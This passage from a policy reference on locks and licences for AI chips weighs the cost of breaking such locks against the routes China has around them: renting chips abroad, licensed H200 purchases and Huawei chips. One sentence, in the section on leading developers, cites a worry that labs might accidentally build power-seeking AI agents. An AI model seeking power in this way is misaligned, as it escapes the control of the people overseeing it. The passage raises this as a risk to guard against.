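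Ansari compares the two designs with a third option, which adapts the performance counters already on chips such as the H100. That would be the cheapest option but also the weakest, because firmware can access the counters, which chipmakers built for debugging. The enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who defeats its one guard defeats the whole safeguard. Nobody has published an estimate of how much routing all of a chip's traffic through a guard would slow it down.

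### How ready they are

Ansari's April 2026 review cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms are at "low technological readiness", with no functional prototypes. However, *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an article from early 2026, reports a successful demonstration of an early FlexHEG prototype in November 2024, the month FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in funding. It found no FlexHEG projects still active, though two start-ups, Tamper Sec and Earendil, were working on physical protection for AI hardware.

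The security features on today's chips are a poor substitute. Ansari quotes a January 2024 RAND report on chip safeguards, led by Gabriel Kulp, which found that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". A GPU is the type of processor that Nvidia sells for AI. The features protect code and data from other users of a shared machine and even from its owner, but their designers generally did not try to stop sophisticated physical attacks. A smuggler's customer has the chip and can attempt such attacks.

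Security standards have a similar gap. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, FIPS 140-3, the American standard for cryptographic hardware, was not written with hostile states explicitly in mind. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware as an open problem.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the safeguard hardware to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become useless for frontier development. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the changeover would therefore finish between mid-2030 and late 2034.

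A licence check in firmware could arrive much sooner, even on chips already sold, but it would depend on a few existing security parts that an attacker could target. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), warns that without security rooted in hardware, "numerous low-cost methods exist" to undermine monitoring. Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, who wrote it, also co-wrote the FlexHEG proposal, so they have a stake in this claim, but it is consistent with RAND's finding about current chips.

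### When a break pays

The inequality at the start of this reference, rearranged, gives the number of chips at which a break starts to pay:

n × (v − b) > B

As before, n is the number of chips to free, v the extra value of each, b the cost of freeing each and B the one-time cost of finding the break. Nobody can measure these costs for a lock that doesn't exist yet, so the figures below are illustrative.

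Suppose a freed chip is worth an extra $15,000, freeing it costs $5,000, and finding the break costs $50 million. Each chip then contributes $10,000 towards the $50 million, so the break is profitable above 5,000 chips. If freeing a chip costs almost nothing, the break is profitable above about 3,300 chips. If freeing a chip costs $20,000, a reseller loses $5,000 on every chip, however many it sells.

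| Illustrative case | Extra value per chip (v) | Cost per chip (b) | Cost of finding it (B) | Pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller, workshop job on each chip | $15,000 | $5,000 | $50 million | 5,000 chips |
| Reseller, software that works on every chip | $15,000 | About zero | $50 million | About 3,300 chips |
| Reseller, laboratory work on each chip | $15,000 | $20,000 | $50 million | Never |
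| State, laboratory work on each chip | $100,000 | $20,000 | $50 million | 625 chips |
| State, same work after a $1 billion search | $100,000 | $20,000 | $1 billion | 12,500 chips |
| Reseller, workshop job learned from somebody else | $15,000 | $5,000 | Zero | The first chip |

The attacker's cost per chip has little effect on the break-even point until it gets close to the value of a freed chip. Raising it from nothing to $5,000 adds only about 1,700 chips to the break-even point. At $14,000 the attacker needs 50,000 chips to break even, and at $15,000 no number is enough. A designer with a limited budget should therefore try to push the cost per chip above what a freed chip is worth, because making the break harder to find only raises the number of chips the attacker needs.

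Ruined chips are part of that cost. Suppose a smuggler paid $30,000 for each locked chip and one attempt in five destroys the chip. For every chip freed, the smuggler pays on average for 1.25 attempts at $5,000 each and loses a quarter of a chip, worth $7,500. This raises the cost per freed chip from $5,000 to $13,750 and the break-even point from 5,000 chips to 40,000. If one attempt in four destroys the chip, the break loses money however many chips are freed. An enclosure that destroys the chip when opened can therefore make the break unprofitable even if it fails most of the time.

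The one-time cost could easily be lower than $50 million. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a paper on preventing people from copying AI models out of chips, estimates that the equipment to take apart and study a chip costs $500,000 to $2 million. Hiring a laboratory costs $5,000 to $10,000 a day. A year at the higher rate would cost less than $4 million, so most of the $50 million would have to go on specialists and failed attempts. If finding a break costs only $10 million, it pays off above 1,000 chips at $5,000 each.

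A broker with 200 chips is below these thresholds but could buy a break that someone else found. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers took 466,000 chips into China in two years. If all those chips had carried the lock, a group that unlocked a tenth of them at a profit of $10,000 each would have made about $466 million, more than nine times what the break cost to find. So n should be the total number of chips held by everyone who might buy the break.

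A large company can own enough chips to make breaking the lock profitable unless it fears getting caught. The overseas cloud company described earlier has 20,000, so at $5,000 a chip it would gain $100 million, or $50 million after paying for the search. If the company is worth $2 billion and exposure would ruin it, a 10% chance of exposure is an expected loss of $200 million. Breaking the lock then doesn't pay, but this depends on whether the chance of exposure is really that high.

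### Why a freed chip is worth more to a state

A reseller can't gain more from a chip than a customer will pay for it. A government that wants chips for its military or national AI programme has no such limit, because it values them for what they let it do. If nobody will sell it more, the alternative is to go without. At $100,000 a chip, laboratory work that costs $20,000 each time is well worth paying for. Governments also already own some of the laboratories, which lowers the one-time cost.

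The value of a freed chip depends partly on export rules. If Washington lets a Chinese buyer purchase H200s, a freed Blackwell chip is worth only its advantage over an H200. A tighter ban raises the value of every freed chip and gives a state more reason to invest in breaking the lock.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) uses similar reasoning in a model for RAND of who will acquire dangerous AI capabilities. Actors weigh the value of a capability against the cost of getting it, so raising the cost changes the decision only for those who value it at close to what it costs. A higher cost could deter a reseller who makes a profit of $1,000 a chip, but is much less likely to deter a state that values a freed chip at $100,000. In the model, the cost of acquiring a capability also falls as hardware improves and knowledge spreads, so controls delay acquisition and may never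 prevent it permanently. Chip locks would probably also become less effective over time, since somebody has to discover each attack only once.

### When a break gets out

If a Chinese government laboratory can unlock chips for Chinese companies, it helps smugglers even if it never deals with them. Smugglers can sell those companies locked chips, perhaps at a discount, and need no technical skill to do so. A lock that China can cheaply defeat therefore does little to stop smuggling into China, even if smugglers can't break it themselves.

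The government might not help every company. It would probably start with the leading AI developers, and it has a good reason to share the break with few companies, because a chipmaker that learns of a break can fix it in the next generation of chips. But a break that only has to be found once costs little to share, and the companies that receive it don't bear the cost of finding it. If using it also costs almost nothing, it is worth using even on a single chip.

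A break might reach people outside China against the Chinese government's wishes. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Within a month one of them was spreading WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in about 150 countries. Washington later blamed North Korea, a lesser state that had not paid to develop the tool. Someone could steal a break for AI chips in the same way, or a contractor who worked on it could sell it.

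Researchers also publish breaks. Ansari points to SGX, the protected area on Intel's processors, where specialists have repeatedly found serious flaws. Publishing a flaw lets the manufacturer fix it, but also reveals it to everyone at once, including the owners of chips that never receive the fix.

Insiders can make a break much cheaper to find. Petrie warns that someone could steal the private key that signs licences. The thief would need to succeed only once, and the cost might be a bribe. Petrie's design builds the matching public key into the chip's circuits so that nobody can alter it, but then nobody can replace it after a theft either.

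A state that helps design or make chips could plant the kind of backdoor that worries Ansari, and a backdoor would be easy to pass on. If the FlexHEG guard is added after manufacture, a thief could also divert some chips before it goes in. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says this would be harder if the guard were part of the chip itself.

One-off breaks are therefore the main weakness in the argument for partial protection. An early FlexHEG memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set a strict standard: governments that impose safety rules must be able to assure that "no credible efforts would be able to flout such rules". A safeguard aimed at smugglers can relax that standard for attacks that require laboratory work on every chip, but only slightly for one-off breaks, because smugglers may end up with any method the best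 laboratory finds.

### Breaks that stay in the laboratory

If an attack needs skilled physical work on every chip, a state can share its instructions but not the equipment, trained staff or hours. The recipient saves the cost of finding the attack but still pays the full cost of using it on each chip. At $20,000 a chip, a reseller who learned the technique for free would still lose money.

The off-switch is meant to force attackers into this kind of work. Suppose a chip has 10,000 blocks and an attacker must physically alter half of them. If one alteration in 10,000 ruins the chip, about four chips in ten won't survive. The attacker would need an error rate nearer one in 100,000. Even at one alteration a minute, which is probably generous to the attacker, each chip would take three and a half days of continuous work. At $5,000 to $10,000 a day, the laboratory would cost $17,000 to $35,000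 a chip, more than the reseller's $15,000.

The same figures cast some doubt on Ansari's view that altering thousands of chips is "economically implausible" even for a state. A state would need about 40,000 B200s to reach 100,000 H100e. Altering them at three and a half days each would occupy nearly 400 workbenches for a year and cost roughly $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion. The B200s themselves would cost $1.2 billion at $30,000 each, so the work might double the price of a frontier-sized cluster, which a determined government could pay. A shortage of tools that are precise enough, and of people who can use them, seems a better reason to expect that the work won't scale.

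But some physical work scales easily. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centres. The workers were rearranging parts around the chip, which takes a factory, not a laboratory. If removing a lock means swapping a component on the circuit board, a smuggling ring could hire a similar workshop. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components so that a chip won't work with parts it isn't paired with.

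A state could also offer to unlock chips that customers send in. The price would have to cover laboratory time that could go to the state's own chips, so the state would probably serve few outsiders. Investigators could also notice valuable hardware moving in and out of one place more easily than a file being shared.

### Making each break worth less

Designers can lower the value of a break as well as raise its cost. CNAS and Petrie and colleagues both want chips that stop working unless their owners install updates, and Petrie and colleagues give every three months as an example. A break worth $15,000 per chip over three years is worth only $1,250 over three months. If each update fixed the flaw, an attacker who paid $5,000 to break each chip would lose money every time. An attacker who could break each chip for free, but had to spend $50 million each quarter on a new flaw, would need 40,000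 chips to break even. Required updates don't help against a break that removes the update requirement itself.

New generations of chips limit a break in a similar way. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last about three years or that manufacturers upgrade them every two, and that each generation fixes the last one's weaknesses. Attackers then have to search again for each generation, and can spread the cost over only that generation's chips. Varying the design within a generation leaves even fewer chips to share the cost of each search. If a manufacturer sold four versions that each needed a separate $50 million search, an attacker would need 5,000 chips of each version to bring the cost down to $10,000 a chip.

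Petrie recommends separate signing keys for each batch of chips, but on their own they protect less than they seem to. If smugglers held 200,000 locked chips, each worth another $15,000 once unlocked, a key that opened all of them would be worth $3 billion. If the chips came evenly from 100 batches, each key would still be worth $30 million, ample for a bribe. Petrie's other proposal, requiring several independent organisations to sign each licence, matters more because a thief would have to corrupt all of them.

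CNAS also recommends a public prize for anyone who finds a hole in the security features of today's AI chips. A prize would help to fix the holes and begin to supply the missing figures on what a break costs. If somebody claimed a $1 million prize within a month, an estimate of $50 million for a break would be implausible. If the prize went unclaimed for years, that would be some evidence that the features are strong, though a government laboratory with a working break wouldn't claim it.

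### Looking for traces

Ansari would settle for tamper evidence against states. It suits breaks that need work on each chip, because the more chips a state alters, the easier it is to find one. If a state has 200,000 declared chips and has tampered with 10,000, an inspector who examines 60 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. To avoid detection, the state would have to alter too few chips to gain much. The method requires that the chips be declared and that inspectors can reach them, so it works for a treaty but not for chips smuggled into China.

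Petrie proposes examining samples in the same way to catch backdoors added at the factory, by taking some finished chips apart and comparing them with the design. If 1% of a production run carried a backdoor, inspectors would need to dismantle about 300 chips for a 95% chance of including an affected chip. At $30,000 each, that would cost $9 million. Inspectors would also have to recognise the backdoor, which O'Gara and colleagues warn gets harder as chips become larger and more complex.

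A licence forged with a stolen signing key is mathematically valid and leaves no mark on the chip, so an inspector with a microscope would find nothing wrong. The evidence would be in the authoriser's records, which would contain no licence for a chip that was running. Inspectors of locked chips would therefore need a list of every licence issued and the right to switch a chip on to see whether it works.

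## Checking the routes that avoid the safeguard

A Chinese developer that can't unlock a smuggled chip may not need one. It can rent chips in a foreign data centre, buy chips that Washington has licensed for sale to China, or use chips made in China. None of these routes requires breaking a safeguard, so even a perfect lock denies the developer only what it can't get in other ways. This is the substitution argument, and it applies to any control that closes one source of supply and leaves others open:

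computing power denied = amount the safeguard stops × (1 − share the buyer replaces)

Epoch AI's median estimate implies that smugglers brought about 330,000 H100e a year into China in 2024 and 2025. Suppose locks had stopped 80% of that, or 264,000 H100e a year. The net loss to buyers would have been 66,000 a year if they had replaced three-quarters of the blocked chips from other sources, and 198,000 if they had replaced a quarter.

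How much buyers can replace depends on whether the other routes have spare capacity. Chinese companies were smuggling and renting at the same time, which suggests that neither route met their needs. The routes also suit different uses. Renting is enough for training frontier models, analysing intelligence and most commercial work, according to Noah Tan's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), but autonomous weapons and split-second battlefield decisions still need chips on the spot.

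### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent almost any AI chip it could not lawfully buy. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had a Singapore subsidiary rent more than 2,000 B200s in Norway from Nscale, a British AI cloud provider (Morales 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). That subsidiary supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

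Location checks don't detect this, because the chips are where their owners say they are. An operating licence would not stop it either, unless the authority that renews the licence knew who the tenants were and objected to them.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the amount China rents between about 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure starts with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million, and subtracting the chips that American frontier developers use leaves about 11 million. A closer look at smaller owners reduces this to about 9 million that anybody could rent. Chinese companies could reach that figure only if every other customer in the world rented nothing, so it is a ceiling rather than a plausible estimate. The lower figure is based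 on what journalists have uncovered, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it.

ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million H100e has a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It counts known clusters and applies a multiplier to account for unreported ones. The newsletter asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese customers, and none would say. Its separate estimate from Chinese demand gave almost the same national total, but changing one assumption in that calculation by a single percentage point moves the answer by about 186,000 H100e. The best available figure is about 1 million, which is roughly 50% larger than Epoch AI's median for smuggling.

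Before the rules changed, the amount was expected to grow quickly, reaching 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, according to a forecast in the South China Morning Post cited by the Russian technology site ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

The time signals take to travel between China and a data centre abroad seems to matter little when Chinese companies train large models on rented chips. The chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the customer only has to send the training data and collect the finished model. Tan also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs because of the delay, but a reader objected that it hardly matters for training and thought China's limits on sending its citizens'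 data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls, moved to close this route on 16 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect three days later. It requires a licence to export advanced chips, or to pass them on abroad, when the seller knows they will go to a data centre supplying "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary would therefore count as Chinese.

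BIS defines "significant" in points of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. The limit is 12 million points, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so it scores 989 × 16 = 15,824 points:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

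That is about 760 H100s, or 300 B200s. The conversion can be checked against an earlier rule, in which the Biden administration planned to cap many countries' imports at 790 million points each. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), from the research firm Rhodium Group, equated that cap with roughly 50,000 H100s, which works out to about 15,800 points a chip. The November rule formally cancelled the cap, which no administration had enforced.

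The new limit of 760 H100s is less than 1% of the 100,000 H100e that marked frontier-relevant compute at the end of 2025. INF Tech's chips in Indonesia come to about 5,750 H100e, more than seven times the limit, and ByteDance's in Norway come to at least 5,000. Tan writes that INF Tech had enough chips to fine-tune a frontier model (adapt an existing one with further training) but far too few to train a new one. A company that stays under the limit can do smaller fine-tuning jobs or serve a finished model to a modest number of users.

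Data centres that already supply more than the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to obtain a licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban renting, and how much renting it stops will depend on how many licences BIS grants. The rule also covers a data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips for another purpose.

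A Chinese company could try to stay below the limit everywhere by renting from many data centres. Reaching 100,000 H100e this way would take at least 132 data centres. BIS counts linked data centres together if they share work as a single system, so an operator couldn't split one cluster across several buildings to avoid the limit. A customer could still spread its rentals over operators that don't know about one another. That would work well for answering users' questions, since each data centre can handle its own share of the traffic, but badly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between distant sites are much slower than those inside a building.

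Hiding the customer is probably easier. Tan points to shell companies that conceal the true owner and private networks that disguise where a user is connecting from. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that data centres serving companies from the listed countries must now identify their end users. The operators will do most of that work, and they lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away. Tan adds that American government auditors have found BIS already stretched by the controls on physical shipments.

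The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what online shoppers and social-media users see. That exemption could be large for a company like ByteDance, because the chips that rank videos can usually train a language model too, so someone would have to check what the tenant was running. Tan notes that cloud companies have the technical ability to check but generally say they don't do it.

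Data centres inside the United States are a larger gap because they hold about 72% of the world's AI computing power. Selling a chip to an American company for domestic use is not an export, so BIS has few powers over who rents it. Tan warned in May that closing only the foreign route would push Chinese companies towards the American one. Tan thinks some probably rent there already, but that Chinese companies most likely prefer other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil. The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would close both routes by treating remote access as an export.

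A chip lock could help enforce this rule. BIS threatens "future export restrictions" against data centres that carry on without a licence, but that threat means little to an operator that already has all the chips it wants. If its chips needed new permission every month, BIS could ask the authoriser to stop granting it.

Early signs are that Chinese developers can't easily replace what they rent. Reuters reported in late November that the limits could delay some Chinese models and lengthen the time between major updates, according to Crawford.

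### Buying chips with a licence

The US government itself opened the second route in January 2026, when BIS began to consider licences for H200 sales to China case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The buyer must screen out forbidden remote users, and the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The rule also limits sales of a product to China to half the volume sold in the United States.

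These sales could be very large, since an H200 counts as one H100e. Crawford cites House committee records showing that the Commerce Department cleared Chinese companies to buy 879,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD in the six months to May 2026. That is more chips, and probably more computing power, than Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling. Licences reportedly limit each customer to 75,000 chips (King), so no single buyer could reach 100,000 H100e from these sales alone.

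Few of the approved chips have reached mainland China, because Beijing also has to let them in. It wants its AI industry to depend less on American hardware and has not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each, while the stockpile of 600,000 remains in Hong Kong. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips have already passed US export controls, and Beijing could let them into the mainland.

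Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate of smuggling, forecast earlier in 2026 that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s that year, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 H100e each, the median is about 800,000 H100e. He expected licensed H200s to supply about 60% of this total, or 480,000 chips, and Huawei about 25%. The remaining 15% would be smuggled chips and Huawei processors made illegally abroad through intermediaries.

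The stockpile in Hong Kong is larger than the number of H200s in that forecast, so Beijing's reluctance has a big effect. If no H200s entered China, its new computing power would fall from 800,000 to 320,000 H100e, and the share from smuggling and illegal manufacture would rise from 15% to almost 38%. A lock that stopped smuggling would then remove more than twice as large a share of China's new computing power.

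If a new safeguard cut off smuggled Blackwell chips, Beijing could also replace them by letting in some of the H200s in the stockpile. Each H200 is weaker than a Blackwell, but 600,000 of them would make up for nearly two years of smuggling at the earlier rate. To prevent this, Washington could only refuse further licences, which would not affect the chips already in Hong Kong.

### Using chips made in China

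The third route is entirely outside American control once the chips exist, because a Chinese chipmaker has no reason to install an American safeguard. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026 (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). A 910C is worth about 0.76 H100e and a 910B about a third, so together they equal roughly 890,000 H100e. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled by the end of 2025.

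Huawei may also be growing faster than Grunewald expected. His forecast of 25% comes to about 200,000 H100e, or some 260,000 of the 910C, for all of 2026. ChinaTalk, using earlier Epoch AI data, counted 650,000 of these chips, 257,000 fewer than the March figure. If Huawei sold all 257,000 in early 2026, it nearly matched the year's forecast in a few months. But some of the difference could come from Epoch AI revising its older figures.

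Making the processors is no longer Huawei's main problem. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all that capacity for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. SMIC has other customers, but even a small part of its capacity would be enough for far more chips than Huawei has sold.

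The shortage is in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor and keep it supplied with data. Without them, a processor is of little use for large AI models. The United States restricts exports of this memory to China, and Chinese manufacturers are still learning to make it in quantity. Grunewald expects output to grow substantially in 2027 and 2028 as CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, expands. Until then, Huawei can't do much to replace other chips that China loses, however high demand is.

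Cottier and Bye estimated how much computing power Huawei's chips provide at the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia. Using the size and number of cooling units in satellite images, they estimated that four buildings there could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Three of the four were running. From the dates when the buildings opened and the chips Huawei was selling a few months earlier, they estimated that Horinger had about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the 910B in operation. Together these chips provide about 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. After a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

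A Chinese operator can now build a cluster close to the frontier threshold of late 2025 without any foreign chips, but the frontier has since moved well beyond that. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

Chip safeguards can't close this route, but controls on memory and chipmaking equipment can slow it. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, by reducing the ways a factory can show that an order is permitted. However, each new restriction gives Beijing another reason to speed up its own production, as Tan notes, and a chip lock that worked would do the same.

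### Who would still face the lock

The three routes are open to very different people. The table assumes that BIS enforces the November rule reasonably well.

| Actor | Renting | Licensed purchase | Chinese-made chips | What a lock on new chips would deny it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | Only as a front for somebody else | No | No profit in smuggling them into China | Its main trade, unless it can buy a break |
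| Small Chinese firm | Yes, up to the limit | Possible, if both governments agree | Yes, when supplies allow | Little |
| Lesser state on good terms with Washington | Yes | Yes, sometimes with a licence | Hardly any for now | Resale, and use after a quarrel |
| Lesser state under embargo | Through fronts, or in small amounts | No, in practice | Only with Beijing's help | Most of what it could get |
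| China | Yes, but shrinking | Yes, if Beijing agrees | Yes | Part of its supply |

The three routes compete with smuggling. Every company that rents a Blackwell cluster in Malaysia or receives a licensed H200 has less reason to pay extra for a smuggled chip. Smugglers can also still obtain chips sold before locks became standard. If the world's stock reaches about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, smuggling 330,000 a year would take less than 1% of it annually. A lock introduced in 2028 would therefore restrict smuggling only slowly, as the unlocked chips aged and buyers wanted newer ones.

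Small firms have the least to fear from a lock. A Chinese start-up that wants 300 H100s can rent them lawfully in Singapore and avoid the risk of buying hardware that Nvidia won't service. The overseas cloud company that supplies these rentals, with 20,000 chips, has more to lose. The November rule and the risk of losing access to the next generation of chips restrain it. A lock would make that threat immediate by putting the chips it already owns at risk.

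A friendly lesser state can usually buy the chips it wants. The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but sales to American companies operating there are exempt if the seller reports them. The lock would matter to such a state mainly if the state later fell out with Washington, because it could not quickly replace a locked data centre with Chinese chips. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

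States under embargo have the fewest alternatives. American companies can't lawfully sell them advanced chips without a licence, which they are very unlikely to get, and the rental limit applies to these states' companies as it does to China's. They could still rent through a front company, and China could supply them from its own scarce stock. But for most of them smuggling is the obvious way to acquire a large cluster, so a lock would restrict them more than anyone else in the table, unless someone sold them a way to break it.

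For China, the effect depends on what happens to the other routes. ChinaTalk's count of the computing power that Chinese companies can use, adjusted to use Epoch AI's higher smuggling figure, comes to about 3 million H100e, of which smuggled chips make up about 22%. If the November rule ended all foreign renting, smuggled chips would be about 33% of what remained. If Beijing then let in the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong, the share would fall to about 25%. These are shares of chips that China already has, which a new lock could not affect, but they show how much the value of stopping smuggling varies with decisions unrelated to the lock's strength.

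## Deciding whether the dangerous actors are left free

A lock would restrict smugglers and embargoed states more than it would restrict China, and it would barely affect a small firm that can rent chips. Whether that is good enough depends on which of these actors are dangerous. In May 2025, soon after lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, Hoefer (2025), a government-relations strategist in Washington, criticized the bill in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. Hoefer expected it to cost responsible American companies time and money "while doing little to disrupt the behavior of bad actors", who already have networks for hiding a chip's final user. Hoefer would rather the government vetted customers better and monitored resellers and cloud companies more closely.

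Hoefer's argument about location tracking also applies to locks, and it can be made stronger. China, the rival that worries Washington most, can probably break the lock. The companies that build the most powerful models hold their chips lawfully, and criminals and terrorists may not need restricted chips at all. If all this is right, a lock mostly stops brokers who want money and companies that want to train ordinary models. Testing this means estimating, for each harm, how much computing power it needs and who has that much.

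### A rival power's military and economic use

China's laboratories can only unlock chips that somebody has delivered. Smuggled chips make up about a third of the computing power in China, by Epoch AI's median estimate, and the smugglers have no laboratories. If their customers stop buying because the chips are locked, China loses that supply unless the state takes over the unlocking. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips. If each took three and a half days of laboratory work, the earlier estimate for an off-switch, unlocking them all would keep nearly 2,700 workbenches busy for a year. This argument fails if the state finds a single break that unlocks the chips without laboratory work on each one.

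CNAS also thinks smuggling has helped China a good deal. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smuggled chips supplied 1% to 40% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%, and 1% to 30% of the capacity for running finished models, with a median of 6%. Epoch AI's estimate is higher partly because it includes 2025, when smugglers moved to the much faster Blackwell chips.

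CNAS adds that Chinese developers had trained only two of 22 notable Chinese models on Chinese chips. This shows how much they relied on foreign chips, but not how much they relied on smugglers, because they could have trained many of the other 20 on chips that Nvidia sold lawfully or that they rented abroad.

A lock would probably hurt China's economy more than its armed forces. Suppose the Chinese military needs 10,000 H100e to analyse intelligence and run its own models. That is 0.5% of the roughly 2 million H100e in China, and would be 0.75% if every smuggled chip disappeared. Beijing can supply the military first, so companies would bear most of the shortage. The shortage would affect the military later, and only if it relies on models that those companies train. A lock is therefore more useful to a government that wants to slow China's AI industry than to one that wants to deny China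 a particular weapon.

The six leading Chinese companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, though a shortage of chips is only one possible reason for the gap. Epoch AI also thinks Huawei's output of computing power could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. In that case, China would find it increasingly hard to replace smuggled chips with its own.

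### Accidents and abuse of power at the leading developers

The companies that build the most powerful models could do great harm without breaking any export rule. O'Gara and colleagues worry that developers might accidentally build AI agents that seek power, and that AI could concentrate power in a few people. Most of the chips involved are held lawfully in the United States, so checks on exported chips don't cover them.

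These companies' share of the world's chips is likely to grow. The five leading developers probably had less than half of the working total at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and grow a third faster than the world as a whole, which would give them about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast, and economic limits could slow their growth before then.

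O'Gara and colleagues conclude that hardware safeguards should target this handful of companies, and that doing so would be easier and more desirable than policing start-ups and universities. In effect, they accept part of the "wrong target" objection and respond by proposing a different target.

The most modest domestic use would be to check what developers report. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required reports on models above 10^26. Ansari points out that such rules rely on the developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. A chip could keep a signed count of its calculations, and a regulator could add up the counts. At a third of its top speed, an H100 does about 330 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so a cluster of 100,000 would pass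 10^26 in about 35 days. An inspector who visited every three months could miss the training run, but the counts would record it.

Chips could also encrypt the links between them. A regulator could then confirm which chips were working together and, if the law allowed, cap the number. A stricter rule would grant a large cluster its operating licence only after the developer had completed the required safety tests. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a stronger idea, multiparty control, in which a large training run can't begin until several parties have approved it. Ansari considers this speculative, because nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens if one of the parties doesn't respond.

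A breakable safeguard suits domestic regulation better than export control. A developer in California has a known address, employees who might report cheating, and a business to lose, so it has good reason to fear leaving signs of tampering. It could afford a far better laboratory than any smuggling ring, but it would face a much greater penalty for using one to break the safeguard. Ansari thinks that where cloud companies cooperate, near-term domestic rules could rely even on the performance counters already on today's chips, though these are the weakest option against cheating.

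There would still be gaps. A count of calculations measures the size of a training run but does not directly measure how dangerous the model is. Ansari, citing work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists ways to raise a model's abilities without crossing a threshold, such as fine-tuning an existing model or giving it more computing power when it answers questions. Software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic has been 95% accurate across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on a company trying to disguise its work.

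A lock also wouldn't help much if a government and a developer abused their power together, since the government would probably control the lock. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a possible answer, in which a group of states jointly sets the rules that chips enforce. Governments would have to agree to share that control, and the ones most likely to abuse it would be the least willing.

Congress would have to pass a new law for any of this, because the Chip Security Act covers exports. Aarne and Petrie point out that a domestic rule built into every chip would also apply to smuggled chips, which would still not work for forbidden development even out of reach of the authorities. Regulators would then have less need to know who owned each chip.

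### Misuse by small groups

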